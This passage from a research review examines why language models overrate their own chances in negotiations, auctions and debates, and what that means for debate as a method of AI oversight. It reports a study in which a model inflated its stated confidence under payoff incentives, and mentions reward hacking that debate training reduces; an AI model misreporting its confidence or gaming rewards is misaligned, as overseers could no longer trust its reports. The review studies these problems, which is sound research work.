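The combined error in the leading models' beliefs also stayed level or rose over ten rounds of negotiation, and errors about stance were the largest part of it. This suggests that the models didn't learn from the counterpart's offers, although the later rounds include only negotiations that hadn't ended yet, and those may have involved counterparts that were harder to read.

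Zhang and colleagues also tested models with better information about the counterpart's hidden traits. One version gave the model the best estimate that the negotiation so far allowed, and another gave it the true values. The table compares the resulting improvement with the gap between each model's usual results and those of a calculated reference strategy.

| Model | Share of gap closed by the best estimate | Further share closed by the truth | Share left |
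|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Telling the three stronger models the truth about the other side helped them a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 even beat the reference strategy, which had to work from estimates. These models can evidently use such facts when they are certain. Giving the models the best estimate helped much less, either because it added little to what they had already inferred or because they couldn't turn an uncertain estimate into a better offer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

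The models' responses to the counterpart's messages are clearer evidence that they don't simply ignore the other side. In some negotiations, the tone of the messages reflected the counterpart's true stance, and in others it was always neutral. The rules for setting prices were the same in both. A model that ignored tone should therefore have done equally well either way, but all 13 captured less of the available gain when the tone was informative. The difference was between 1 and 6 percentage points, and for nine models it was too large to put down to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models conceded too much in response to warm messages and also bargained worse under pressure.

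### Knowing what the other side wants

A seller who knows that a buyer badly wants an extended warranty can offer one in return for a higher price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such trades in their paper *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. In their main experiments, two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, bargained over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each copy had its own private weights for the terms. In some conditions, one or both copies also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The table shows how well each side did on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is its ideal deal.

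| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three standard errors. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two standard errors and could be chance. If these averages cover only completed deals, as in the study's second experiment, the seller's loss is larger once each failed negotiation is counted as 0. The seller's average then falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when it receives the information, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

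The copies could often identify what the other side wanted. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract the copies' beliefs from their written reasoning, then compared these with the other side's true priorities. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. Their prompts included the priorities, so this partly tests whether they could repeat the prompt, but uninformed copies also did better than chance.

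They used this knowledge poorly. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. A side that made a concession rarely gained anything on its own priorities in the same offer. If only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior didn't make up for it on price. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the buyer gave way. The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much each side cared about price.

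The car sellers responded to the buyer's wishes, but treated them as requests to satisfy rather than as things to trade. This suggests that they failed to use what they knew, which is different from opponent neglect. A seller that ignored the buyer's priorities would make the same offers with or without the summary, much as the debaters gave almost the same win estimates whether or not they had been told that the opponent was highly skilled.

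The information still made the deals more efficient. A deal is efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053. The copies were therefore able to use the information for their joint benefit, and a general habit of being accommodating might explain why they didn't use it for their individual benefit.

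To make trades explicit, Cosentino and colleagues also had both copies fill in a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return and a complete package. This didn't make the deals more efficient. When neither side was informed, the average distance from an efficient deal was 0.095 with the template and 0.084 without it. When both were informed, it was 0.058 with the template and 0.053 without it. Among informed copies, the template raised failed negotiations from 13% to 20%, although that difference could be chance. In one example, both sides proposed sensible packages that conflicted with each other. Stating a trade is evidently easier than planning a series of offers around how the other side will respond.

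### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows exactly how much. Winners of these auctions tend to lose money because they don't consider that winning means the other bidders' estimates were lower. This tendency is called the winner's curse.

Suppose several people bid for a jar that contains $20 in coins. Each estimates its value independently and is equally likely to guess $14 or $26. Everyone bids $2 less than their estimate, hoping to make $2, and the highest bidder wins the jar and pays what they bid.

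With two bidders, there is a one in four chance that both estimates are low. The winner then pays $12 and makes $8. Otherwise at least one estimate is high, and the winner pays $24 and loses $4. The average result is

¼ × 8 − ¾ × 4 = −$1

The highest estimate tends to be too high, even though each bidder's estimate is right on average. With two bidders, the highest estimate averages $23. A bidder who wins probably had the higher estimate, and should expect it to be $3 too high. Bidding $3 below the estimate would only break even. With four bidders, the highest estimate averages $25.25, so a winner who bid $2 below their estimate loses $3.25 on average. With seven bidders, the average loss is $3.91.

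None of this depends on the rivals' strength, since everyone in the example is equally good at estimating. Even a bidder that knew exactly how many rivals there are, how they bid and how often it will win would lose money if it treated the value of the jar as unrelated to whether it wins. It would estimate its chance of winning correctly but overestimate its profit. Cohen and Li (2026) define the mistake this way in *Cursed Rationalizability*, where "cursed" players correctly predict how often others will take each action but respond as if those actions revealed nothing about the true state of the world.

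The same mistake can draw a firm into a bad market. In an example adapted from Cohen and Li, a market is good three times out of four, and a well-informed rival enters only when it is good. A second firm can't tell. It earns 1 if it enters alongside the rival. If it enters alone, it loses 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one. The rival stays out only when the market is bad, so entry is worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½

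A cursed firm correctly expects the rival to stay out a quarter of the time, but it doesn't realise that this means the market is bad. It values entering alone at ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2, and therefore values entry at

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = +¼

So it enters and loses money on average. The volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's market-entry game may have made a different mistake, since they seemed to overlook their rivals' skill.

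In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) found the winner's curse in language models. The table shows the results for copies of GPT-4o, an older model, bidding against each other. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

| Bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made money | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made money |
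|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

People also lose more as the number of bidders grows. Shah and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Kagel and Levin (1986), in which winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

GPT-4o allowed for some of the danger. In the study's standard common-value auction, each estimate could be up to $20 too high or too low. The highest of n such estimates is too high by 20 × (n − 1) / (n + 1) on average, which is $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. If the auctions in the table used the same settings and the highest estimate usually won, the winners bid roughly $9 below their estimates whatever the number of rivals. Their average loss grew by $3.01 between four bidders and seven, almost exactly matching the $3 increase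 in the highest estimate's average error. This is what would happen if GPT-4o lowered its bids by about the same amount regardless of how many rivals it had.

Results for GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from 2025, help to distinguish the winner's curse from a general failure to account for rivals. Shah and colleagues also ran private-value auctions, where each bidder knows what the item is worth to it and the others' estimates are irrelevant. A first-price bidder must still consider its rivals, because a lower bid makes a larger profit but wins less often. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the standard solution is to bid two thirds of one's own value. GPT-5 mini's bids differed from this by 0.1% on average. In first-price common-value auctions, its average error was 30%. The two percentages use different scales, but the first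 error is negligible and the second is substantial. GPT-5 mini was able to account for competition but did not fully account for what winning would reveal. However, the private-value solution is in many textbooks, so the model may have memorized the formula.

A direct test would be to ask a bidder what the item is worth, then tell it that its bid has won and ask again. A bidder that takes account of the winner's curse should lower its estimate, and lower it further when there are more rivals. Researchers should also ask the bidder before the auction for its chance of winning, to check whether it misjudges its rivals' bids.

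### When rivals compete for the same partners

A negotiator in a market bargains with a counterpart and also competes with others on its own side. A freight carrier might persuade a shipper to pay $2,100, then lose the job because another carrier agreed to $2,000. A carrier's expected profit depends on both the price and the chance that no rival offers better terms.

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated such a market. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then paired them according to the prices they had agreed. Nine kinds of specialised negotiating program took part, some following written rules and others trained on examples or by trial and error. The researchers also tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading ones. In 36 comparisons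 with the two strongest programs, the language models lost 32 and won none. The other four showed no significant difference.

Those losses don't show that the language models neglected their rivals, since no negotiator could see its rivals' offers. Some losses had nothing to do with strategy; DeepSeek-R1 (70B), for example, found a match only 2.5% of the time because its answers kept exceeding a 90-second limit. Llama 3.3 (70B) made the highest average profit of the 12 participants on the shippers' side, although its lead could have been due to chance.

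One of the specialised programs shows more clearly what can happen when a negotiator has never had to consider rivals. It had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations, with no competitors on its own side. As a carrier, it beat all eight rival programs when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it found a match fell from 62% to 16%. A similar program that had trained against rivals found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition, but it often made less money. The researchers traced this to a difference between the data it received in training and in the tournament.

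Researchers could also use this kind of market for a test based on the sum rule. When nine carriers compete for seven shippers, at most seven can find a match, so if the carriers are calibrated, their estimated chances of a match can't average more than 78%. Researchers could tell language models how many rivals they have, ask each for its chance of a match, and check whether the average falls as shippers become scarcer. They could do the same in a market-entry game, where only a fixed number of entrants can make money.

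## Why might language models overrate their own side?

Models probably overrate their own side partly because training makes them tend to state high confidence, and partly because they treat a text as more reliable when it appears as their own. Good evidence supports both tendencies, but it comes from answering questions rather than from contests. Neither easily explains why debaters' win estimates hardly changed when the prompt described the opponent as highly skilled.

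The table shows how each possible cause should affect a debater's estimate of its own chance of winning. "Falls normally" means the estimate falls by as much as the opponent's strength justifies.

| Possible cause | If the opponent is stronger | If the task is harder for both sides | As the debate goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent neglect | Falls too little | Falls | Rises if both sides speak well |
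| Ownership bias | Falls normally | Stays the same | Rises if each new speech of its own gets extra credit |
| Self-persuasion | Falls normally | Falls if good arguments are harder to find | May rise as the debater argues more |
| Low opinion of rivals | Falls once the debater notices | Stays the same | Falls as the rival's speeches correct the mistake |
| Strategic reporting | Depends on what pays | Depends on what pays | Stays the same if the payoffs do |
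| Habit of stating high numbers | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Stays the same |

### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether language models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. A chatbot conversation is a text divided into turns marked as the user's or the assistant's, so the researchers could place the same answer in either one's turn. In one version of the experiment, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant's turn contains an answer such as "B", and the user asks how confident the model is in it. In the other version, the user's message contains the same answer. The researchers did this with all four options for every question.

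Six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers from the assistant's turn than in answers from the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The researchers call this ownership bias. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 (70B) and 35 points for Qwen3 (30B). For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the difference was 11 points. The direction of the bias is surprising because models often agree too readily with users, which should have made them more confident in the user's answers.

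Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% for the user's answers and between 198% and 315% for the assistant's. Models are therefore overconfident even without ownership bias, and the bias adds to their overconfidence.

The study's proposed fix is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points. Because three quarters of the answers were wrong, anything that lowered confidence would have narrowed the gap. But the fix seems to have done more than lower confidence equally for every answer. The difference was especially clear for one group of wrong answers, in which models had almost no confidence when the answers were presented as the user's but up to 60% when they were presented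 as the assistant's.

The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models had not chosen these answers. The models also judged "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and this slight change in wording may account for some of the difference.

Ownership bias would lead debaters to give their own speeches extra credit. In debates between different models, the log-odds of debaters' estimates of their chances of winning rose by about 0.6 between the first bet and the last, while each debater wrote two more speeches. A credit of 0.3 per speech would be enough to produce that rise. But the log-odds were already about 1.0 after one speech, so the same credit would explain less than a third of the opening level.

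Researchers could test for ownership bias by swapping the labels, so that the opponent's speeches appear in the assistant's turns. If this bias is the cause, the model should favour whichever speeches are labelled as its own, even if it did not write them.

### Do models prefer their own ideas?

A model might also favour its own work because of the content, no matter whose work it is said to be. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this in much newer models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented 288 changes to machine-learning programs. These three models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, predicted how much each change would raise or lower the program's score.

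The researchers compared each model's predictions for its own ideas with the other four models' predictions for the same ideas, correcting for each model's overall optimism. Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01 standard deviations of the actual changes (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). They also showed little general optimism. They predicted almost no change on average for ideas that made no difference to the score, and they underestimated the size of large changes.

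This is good evidence that models don't automatically overrate the kind of idea they would come up with. We can learn less from it about ownership bias, because a model can't favour an idea for being its own unless it knows or guesses that it is. Bansal and colleagues write that each model received the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the resulting code change, but they don't list the name of the idea's author.

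Half of the ideas were also meant to make the score worse. A model that was too sure its ideas would work as intended would overestimate both the improvement from one half and the damage from the other, and these errors could cancel out in the average. Separate averages for the two kinds of idea would show whether this happened. The models had no rival to beat or position to defend either, so the result doesn't rule out bias among debaters.

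### Self-persuasion

People who have to argue for a position tend to start believing in it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested this at four international debating competitions with 473 debaters. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual claims related to the motion were to be true, and how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms. Because the second question is about other rooms, it measures belief in the side separately from the debater's own skill or the opponents'.

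Debaters already leaned towards their own side. On average, those arguing for the motion rated facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than those arguing against it did. They also rated their side's chances in the other rooms 5.9 points higher. Because sides were assigned at random, the difference must come from the assignment and what the debaters did afterwards.

A gap of 5.9 points is small compared with the overconfidence of language models. If two groups' estimates of the same event differ by that much, their confidence in their own sides adds up to about 106%, or an average of 53% each. Models' opening estimates averaged 64% against a copy of themselves and 73% against other models. But Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that laboratory studies have found effects almost five times as large on average, so self-persuasion could be stronger in other settings.

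An hour of debate did not remove the bias. The gap in confidence rose to about 8 points, although the increase could be due to chance. The debaters had not ignored the other side, since they could list more arguments for it than before. Offering €50 instead of €5 for accurate answers made no clear difference either.

Debaters overrated their own side partly because they looked mainly for arguments that supported it and did not allow for how one-sided their search had been. This is close to opponent neglect. If there are many good arguments on both sides of a motion, debaters on each side will find many of their own and become more confident.

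Being told to argue a side might affect a model in a similar way. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older model, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. They then asked it to ignore the essay and rate him as a leader based on its general knowledge. In the larger of two experiments, when they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, it rated Putin 0.9 standard deviations higher after a positive essay than after one on an unrelated subject, and 0.8 lower after a negative essay. The shifts were larger, at 1.2 and 1.1, when they told it that it could choose freely which essay to write. The results under orders are the better comparison for debaters, who don't choose their side.

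Lehr and colleagues recognise that much of this may have a simpler explanation. Language models produce text that fits what came before, so a positive rating becomes more likely after a positive essay. The same tendency could raise a debater's opening estimate, but it does not readily explain why the estimate keeps rising. By the last bet, two of the five speeches in the conversation are the opponent's, so the effect should weaken unless the model's own speeches influence its estimate more than the opponent's do.

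Models can respond to arguments from others. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that persuasion with relevant facts changed GPT-5's stated beliefs in 73% of cases. The debaters' overconfidence is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to take in opposing arguments.

Nobody appears to have tested whether assigning a side changes a model's win estimate. Researchers could ask a model for both sides' chances before assigning it a side, after assigning it, and after the model writes its speech. If the estimate for its own side rises after the assignment but before it writes the speech, the role alone is enough to cause the bias.

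### A low opinion of rivals

A debater may also expect to win because it underestimates most rivals. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* looked for this kind of overplacement in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 (70B), all from 2024. The researchers showed each model ten science questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. They repeated this with the model in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and separately had it answer the questions in each role.

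The models predicted higher scores as experts and lower scores as laymen, but their actual scores stayed about the same. GPT-4o and Llama 3 rated themselves too high relative to a randomly chosen person, which Moore and Healy define as overplacement, while Claude 3 Sonnet was close to accurate. All three models rated themselves too low relative to experts. The paper calls this "overplacement" because its formula subtracts the two sides in the opposite order.

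But playing a role is a weak substitute for facing a rival, because a model that plays a layman still knows everything it knew before. If a model gets 6 out of 10 questions right in either role, but predicts 7 as itself and 4 as a layman, its overplacement is (7 − 4) − (6 − 6) = 3 questions. If a real layman would get 3 right, its overplacement relative to that layman is (7 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 0, because it predicted the difference exactly. The experiment shows only that models' predictions follow the stereotype of a role more than their performance in it.

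A low opinion of rivals could explain why models' opening estimates in the debates were on average 9 points lower when they knew they were facing a copy of themselves, whose ability they had less reason to underrate. But a debater with this bias should become less confident when its rival argues better than expected, and in the debates confidence rose. To measure overplacement properly, researchers could ask each of two models to predict both models' scores on a test, then give the test to both.

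### Strategic reporting

A model may know its odds and report something else because it is rewarded for doing so. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied this in *The Confidence Game*, using a two-round game with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, even if it then failed. On each task, the prompt gave the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and the model chose which of the two numbers to report. If it failed after a high report, it could damage its reputation and lose the fee in the next round.

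The model reported an 85% chance on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%, and on 98% of the tasks where its true chance was 85%. The researchers also gave it real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When they asked for its confidence outside the game, it reported 82% on average and was right 73% of the time. The game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19. It also made the reports less informative, since the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14.

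A model may therefore report an inflated number without having misjudged its odds. However, the prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that its reports need not be true and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment shows that a model will misreport its confidence under such instructions, but it does not show how often this happens without them.

Prasad and Nguyen's debates show little sign of strategic reporting, since public and private bets were almost the same. When a debater's private reasoning included a numerical estimate, the bet was higher about 15% of the time, whether bets were public or private. A bluffing debater would also have had little reason to bet 50 when the prompt said the odds were even. The betting rule gave poor incentives, but it was the same in every round, so it does not explain why the bets rose.

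### Training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of their six models. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained versions in chat format. Post-training made calibration worse, but the base models were already poorly calibrated on this measure. The difference was clearer when the researchers measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to each answer, with the average gap rising from 6 points to 22.

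One reason may be the reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores a language model's answers during training. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. A language model can then earn higher scores by sounding sure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes reward models that penalised hedged statements, although they also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. The evidence is mixed, since the same review mentions a study in which numerical confidence became better calibrated after training on human preferences.

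Human preferences may not be the only cause. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to stay calibrated when they learn by imitating examples, but become overconfident when they learn from rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the most overconfidence in small models rewarded only for correct answers. Such a reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores no worse than one given with doubt.

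Language models may overrate their own side because they state high confidence by default, largely regardless of the question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers, and that most of their wrong answers also came with high confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the inflated confidence to a small group of components inside the models it studied, which raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen this effect but does not test whether it does.

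A default level of confidence would help to explain why the models' estimates of their chances varied so little. In debates between different models, opening estimates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with 35 for the college debaters that Meer and Van Wesep studied. But information can override any such default, since the models lowered their estimates when they debated a copy of themselves.

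All ten debaters had been through post-training, so the debates can't show what it contributed. Researchers could have the base and post-trained versions of one model read the same debates and state each side's chances of winning. If post-training mainly creates a habit of stating high numbers, the post-trained version should give both sides higher chances than the base version does.

### What could make confidence rise during a debate?

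A fixed default can explain a high opening estimate, but the rise in later estimates needs a cause that grows with each round. Ownership bias could be one if the debater gives extra credit to each new speech of its own. Self-persuasion could be another if it strengthens as the debater keeps arguing, though among people the increase after an hour was too small to be certain. Opponent neglect also fits, because each round adds a speech by the debater, which it counts fully, and one by the opponent, which it counts too little.

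The variants of the self-debates weakly suggest that opponent neglect is more likely than ownership bias. If each speech added a fixed amount to a debater's log-odds of winning, the log-odds should have risen equally in every variant. They rose by 0.53 in ordinary self-debates, but by only about 0.3 when the prompt described the opponent as highly skilled. Ownership bias doesn't explain this difference, since the debater's speeches were just as much its own in both cases. Opponent neglect could explain it if the description led debaters to give the opposing speeches more weight.

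But confidence also rose by about 0.3 when the prompt put the odds at 50%, which gave the debater no new information about its opponent's speeches. Any reminder that the contest is close or difficult may keep confidence down, or the difference may be due to chance.

A more direct test would keep a debater's own speeches the same and replace the opponent's with much better ones. If ownership bias explains the overrating, the debater's estimated log-odds of winning should fall as much as those of a neutral reader who saw the same change, whereas they should fall less if the explanation is opponent neglect.

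## What does this mean for using debate to oversee AI?

Opponent neglect does not by itself undermine the case for using debate to oversee AI, because the basic form of debate never uses a debater's estimate of its chance of winning. It could do harm in versions where debaters may concede, stake points or state probabilities, or where a judge treats a debater's confidence as evidence. These risks follow from the rules of each version, and researchers have tested few of them directly.

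### How oversight debate works

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgments of their answers, which becomes difficult when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second system to point out flaws in an answer. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning.

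Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents raise these points themselves, so the judge only has to decide the last one in dispute.

A short debate can settle a very large question in this way. Suppose an agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, but the judge can check only one number at a time. The agent must also say how many of these primes are in the lower half of the range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which half. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.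 In theory, perfect debaters could help a judge with limited computing power solve every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

With real debaters and judges, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest agents should tend to win, and training agents to win should make them honest. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and they ran one small test. An honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, which had to identify the digit. This judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters.

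The method also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same model for both sides is the simplest way to match them.

### Why the basic game doesn't need accurate odds

In the basic game, a debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so two agents that make the same speeches get the same reward, even if one expects to win 90% of the time and the other 50%. When the length of the debate is fixed, the sides are settled and the judge sees only the arguments, debaters should therefore argue their best case whatever their odds, as a defence lawyer does. An agent defending an unpopular truth may have poor odds, but the judge still needs to hear its full case.

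But a debater arguing its best case still has to choose what to say, and opponent neglect can lead it to choose a worse argument. Suppose one argument persuades the judge 80% of the time if nobody answers it, but only 30% of the time after a good reply. Another persuades the judge 65% of the time unanswered and 55% after a good reply. A debater that ignores its opponent will choose the first argument, although the second is more likely to win once the opponent replies well. General optimism would not cause this mistake, since it raises both estimates.

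Training can correct the mistake if the reward comes after the opponent has replied. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 (8B), this way. They had it write two versions of a speech, played out the rest of the debate from each, and taught it to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The debates were about short stories that the judge, another language model, could not read. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from example debates.

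The debaters' replies to each other seem to have helped the judge little. Across training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two cases whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. Either the debaters didn't engage well with the opposing case, or the judge gained little from it when they did.

More recent work has trained stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both a generator, which solved a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes saying the solution was correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

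The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when it trained with a critic and 72.6% when it trained without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Perhaps more importantly, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout debate training, whereas its verdicts became steadily less reliable without a critic. Neither the generator nor the critic had to predict the votes, so the method could work even if both estimated their chances poorly.

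### Conceding and stopping early

A debater's estimate of its chances of winning matters once the debater can act on it. In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, the debate ends when an agent resigns because it no longer believes it can change the judge's mind. But an agent gains nothing by resigning if that counts as an ordinary loss. A designer who wants debaters to give up hopeless cases has to penalize conceding less than an ordinary loss.

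Suppose a win pays +1, a loss −1 and conceding −0.3. A debater with a chance p of winning can expect this from arguing on:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A debater should concede when its chance of winning, p, is below 35%, because its expected score from arguing on, 2p − 1, is then lower than the −0.3 it gets for conceding. A debater with a true chance of 20% can expect −0.6 if it argues on, so it should concede. If it believes its chance is 70%, it expects +0.4 and never concedes, and it scores 0.3 points less per debate on average than if it had conceded. The judge also doesn't get a concession, which would have revealed that the debater itself thought its case was failing. If the debater is defending the wrong answer in 40 such debates, the judge will wrongly side with it in about 8, and concessions would have prevented all of these errors.

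However, a concession shows only that a debater doubts it can persuade this judge. A calibrated debater would concede even with the right answer if the judge were stubborn. Concessions therefore help only if the judge usually recognises the better case.

General optimism would be easier to correct than opponent neglect. If every debater overstated its log-odds by the same amount, the designer could in principle raise the reward for conceding until debaters conceded at the right point. No single reward would work for debaters that ignore their opponents. In the two-weight model, such a debater with a strength of 0.85 estimates a 70% chance of winning against every opponent. That is correct against an average opponent, whose strength is 0, but its true chance against an opponent with a strength of 2.23 is 20%. Any reward that persuades it to concede to the strong opponent will also persuade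 it to concede to the average one.

Neglect can also lead to needless concessions. If a question is hard for both sides, two debaters that ignore each other may each put their chance of winning below 35%. Both will then concede, although each had a 50% chance, and the judge will have to answer the question without help.

Kenton and colleagues used a mild form of conceding in one version of their experiment. The prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. But the critic was still rewarded for votes against the solution, so it had an incentive to ignore the prompt. Rewarding justified confirmations would remove this conflict, but it would require some way to establish that they were justified.

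### Choosing a side and staking points

Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, and both may defend the same one, so neither has to lie. Opponent neglect should do little harm to this choice when there are two answers and the opponent will defend the one the debater doesn't choose. A debater that compares how strong its own case would be for each answer is already comparing the two cases that would be argued in the debate.

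Language models seem to choose sides with the judge in mind. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They recorded each model's answers to 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, then asked which side it would defend before a judge whose description suggested disagreement with its answer. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely did so when given no description of the judge.

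Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect on these choices. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would argue alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although a separate model rated the arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The evidence is limited because the debate judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' views. It picked the same side in about 85% of the repeated debates on each question, whichever models were arguing. Debaters could therefore have won more often with their own beliefs because the judge already agreed with them. Whatever the reason, a debater that has to defend a side it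 doesn't believe should probably lower its estimate of its chances of winning.

The prompt in these debates required debaters to defend their side to the end, so they could not concede. The experiment therefore can't show whether they knew when they were losing.

Some designs might let debaters stake points on the outcome. As with Prasad and Nguyen's token bets, if the winner gains the amount it staked, any debater that thinks it is more likely to win should stake the maximum. If both debaters think so, they stake the same amount, and the stakes don't help the judge tell who is right.

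Overconfidence could occasionally be useful. Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a debater that thinks it is behind has a reason to take risks, as a losing Go player might start a large fight. It might search for a subtle argument that the judge needs to hear, or try to mislead the judge. A losing debater that believes it is ahead has less reason to risk a misleading argument.

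### Judges who read confidence as evidence

If judges can see the debaters' win estimates, they may side with the more confident debater. This helps only if debaters are more confident when they are right. If both debaters put their chances at 83%, the average in Prasad and Nguyen's study, their estimates give the judge no reason to prefer either. A single adviser who is just as confident may be more misleading, because nobody argues against it.

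There is some evidence that people judge better after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after hearing one. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants rated whether claims were true, talked with GPT-4o and then rated them again. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In another 448, one copy argued for a single side, which was correct about half the time.

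| Measure | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Correct judgments after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score after (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 |
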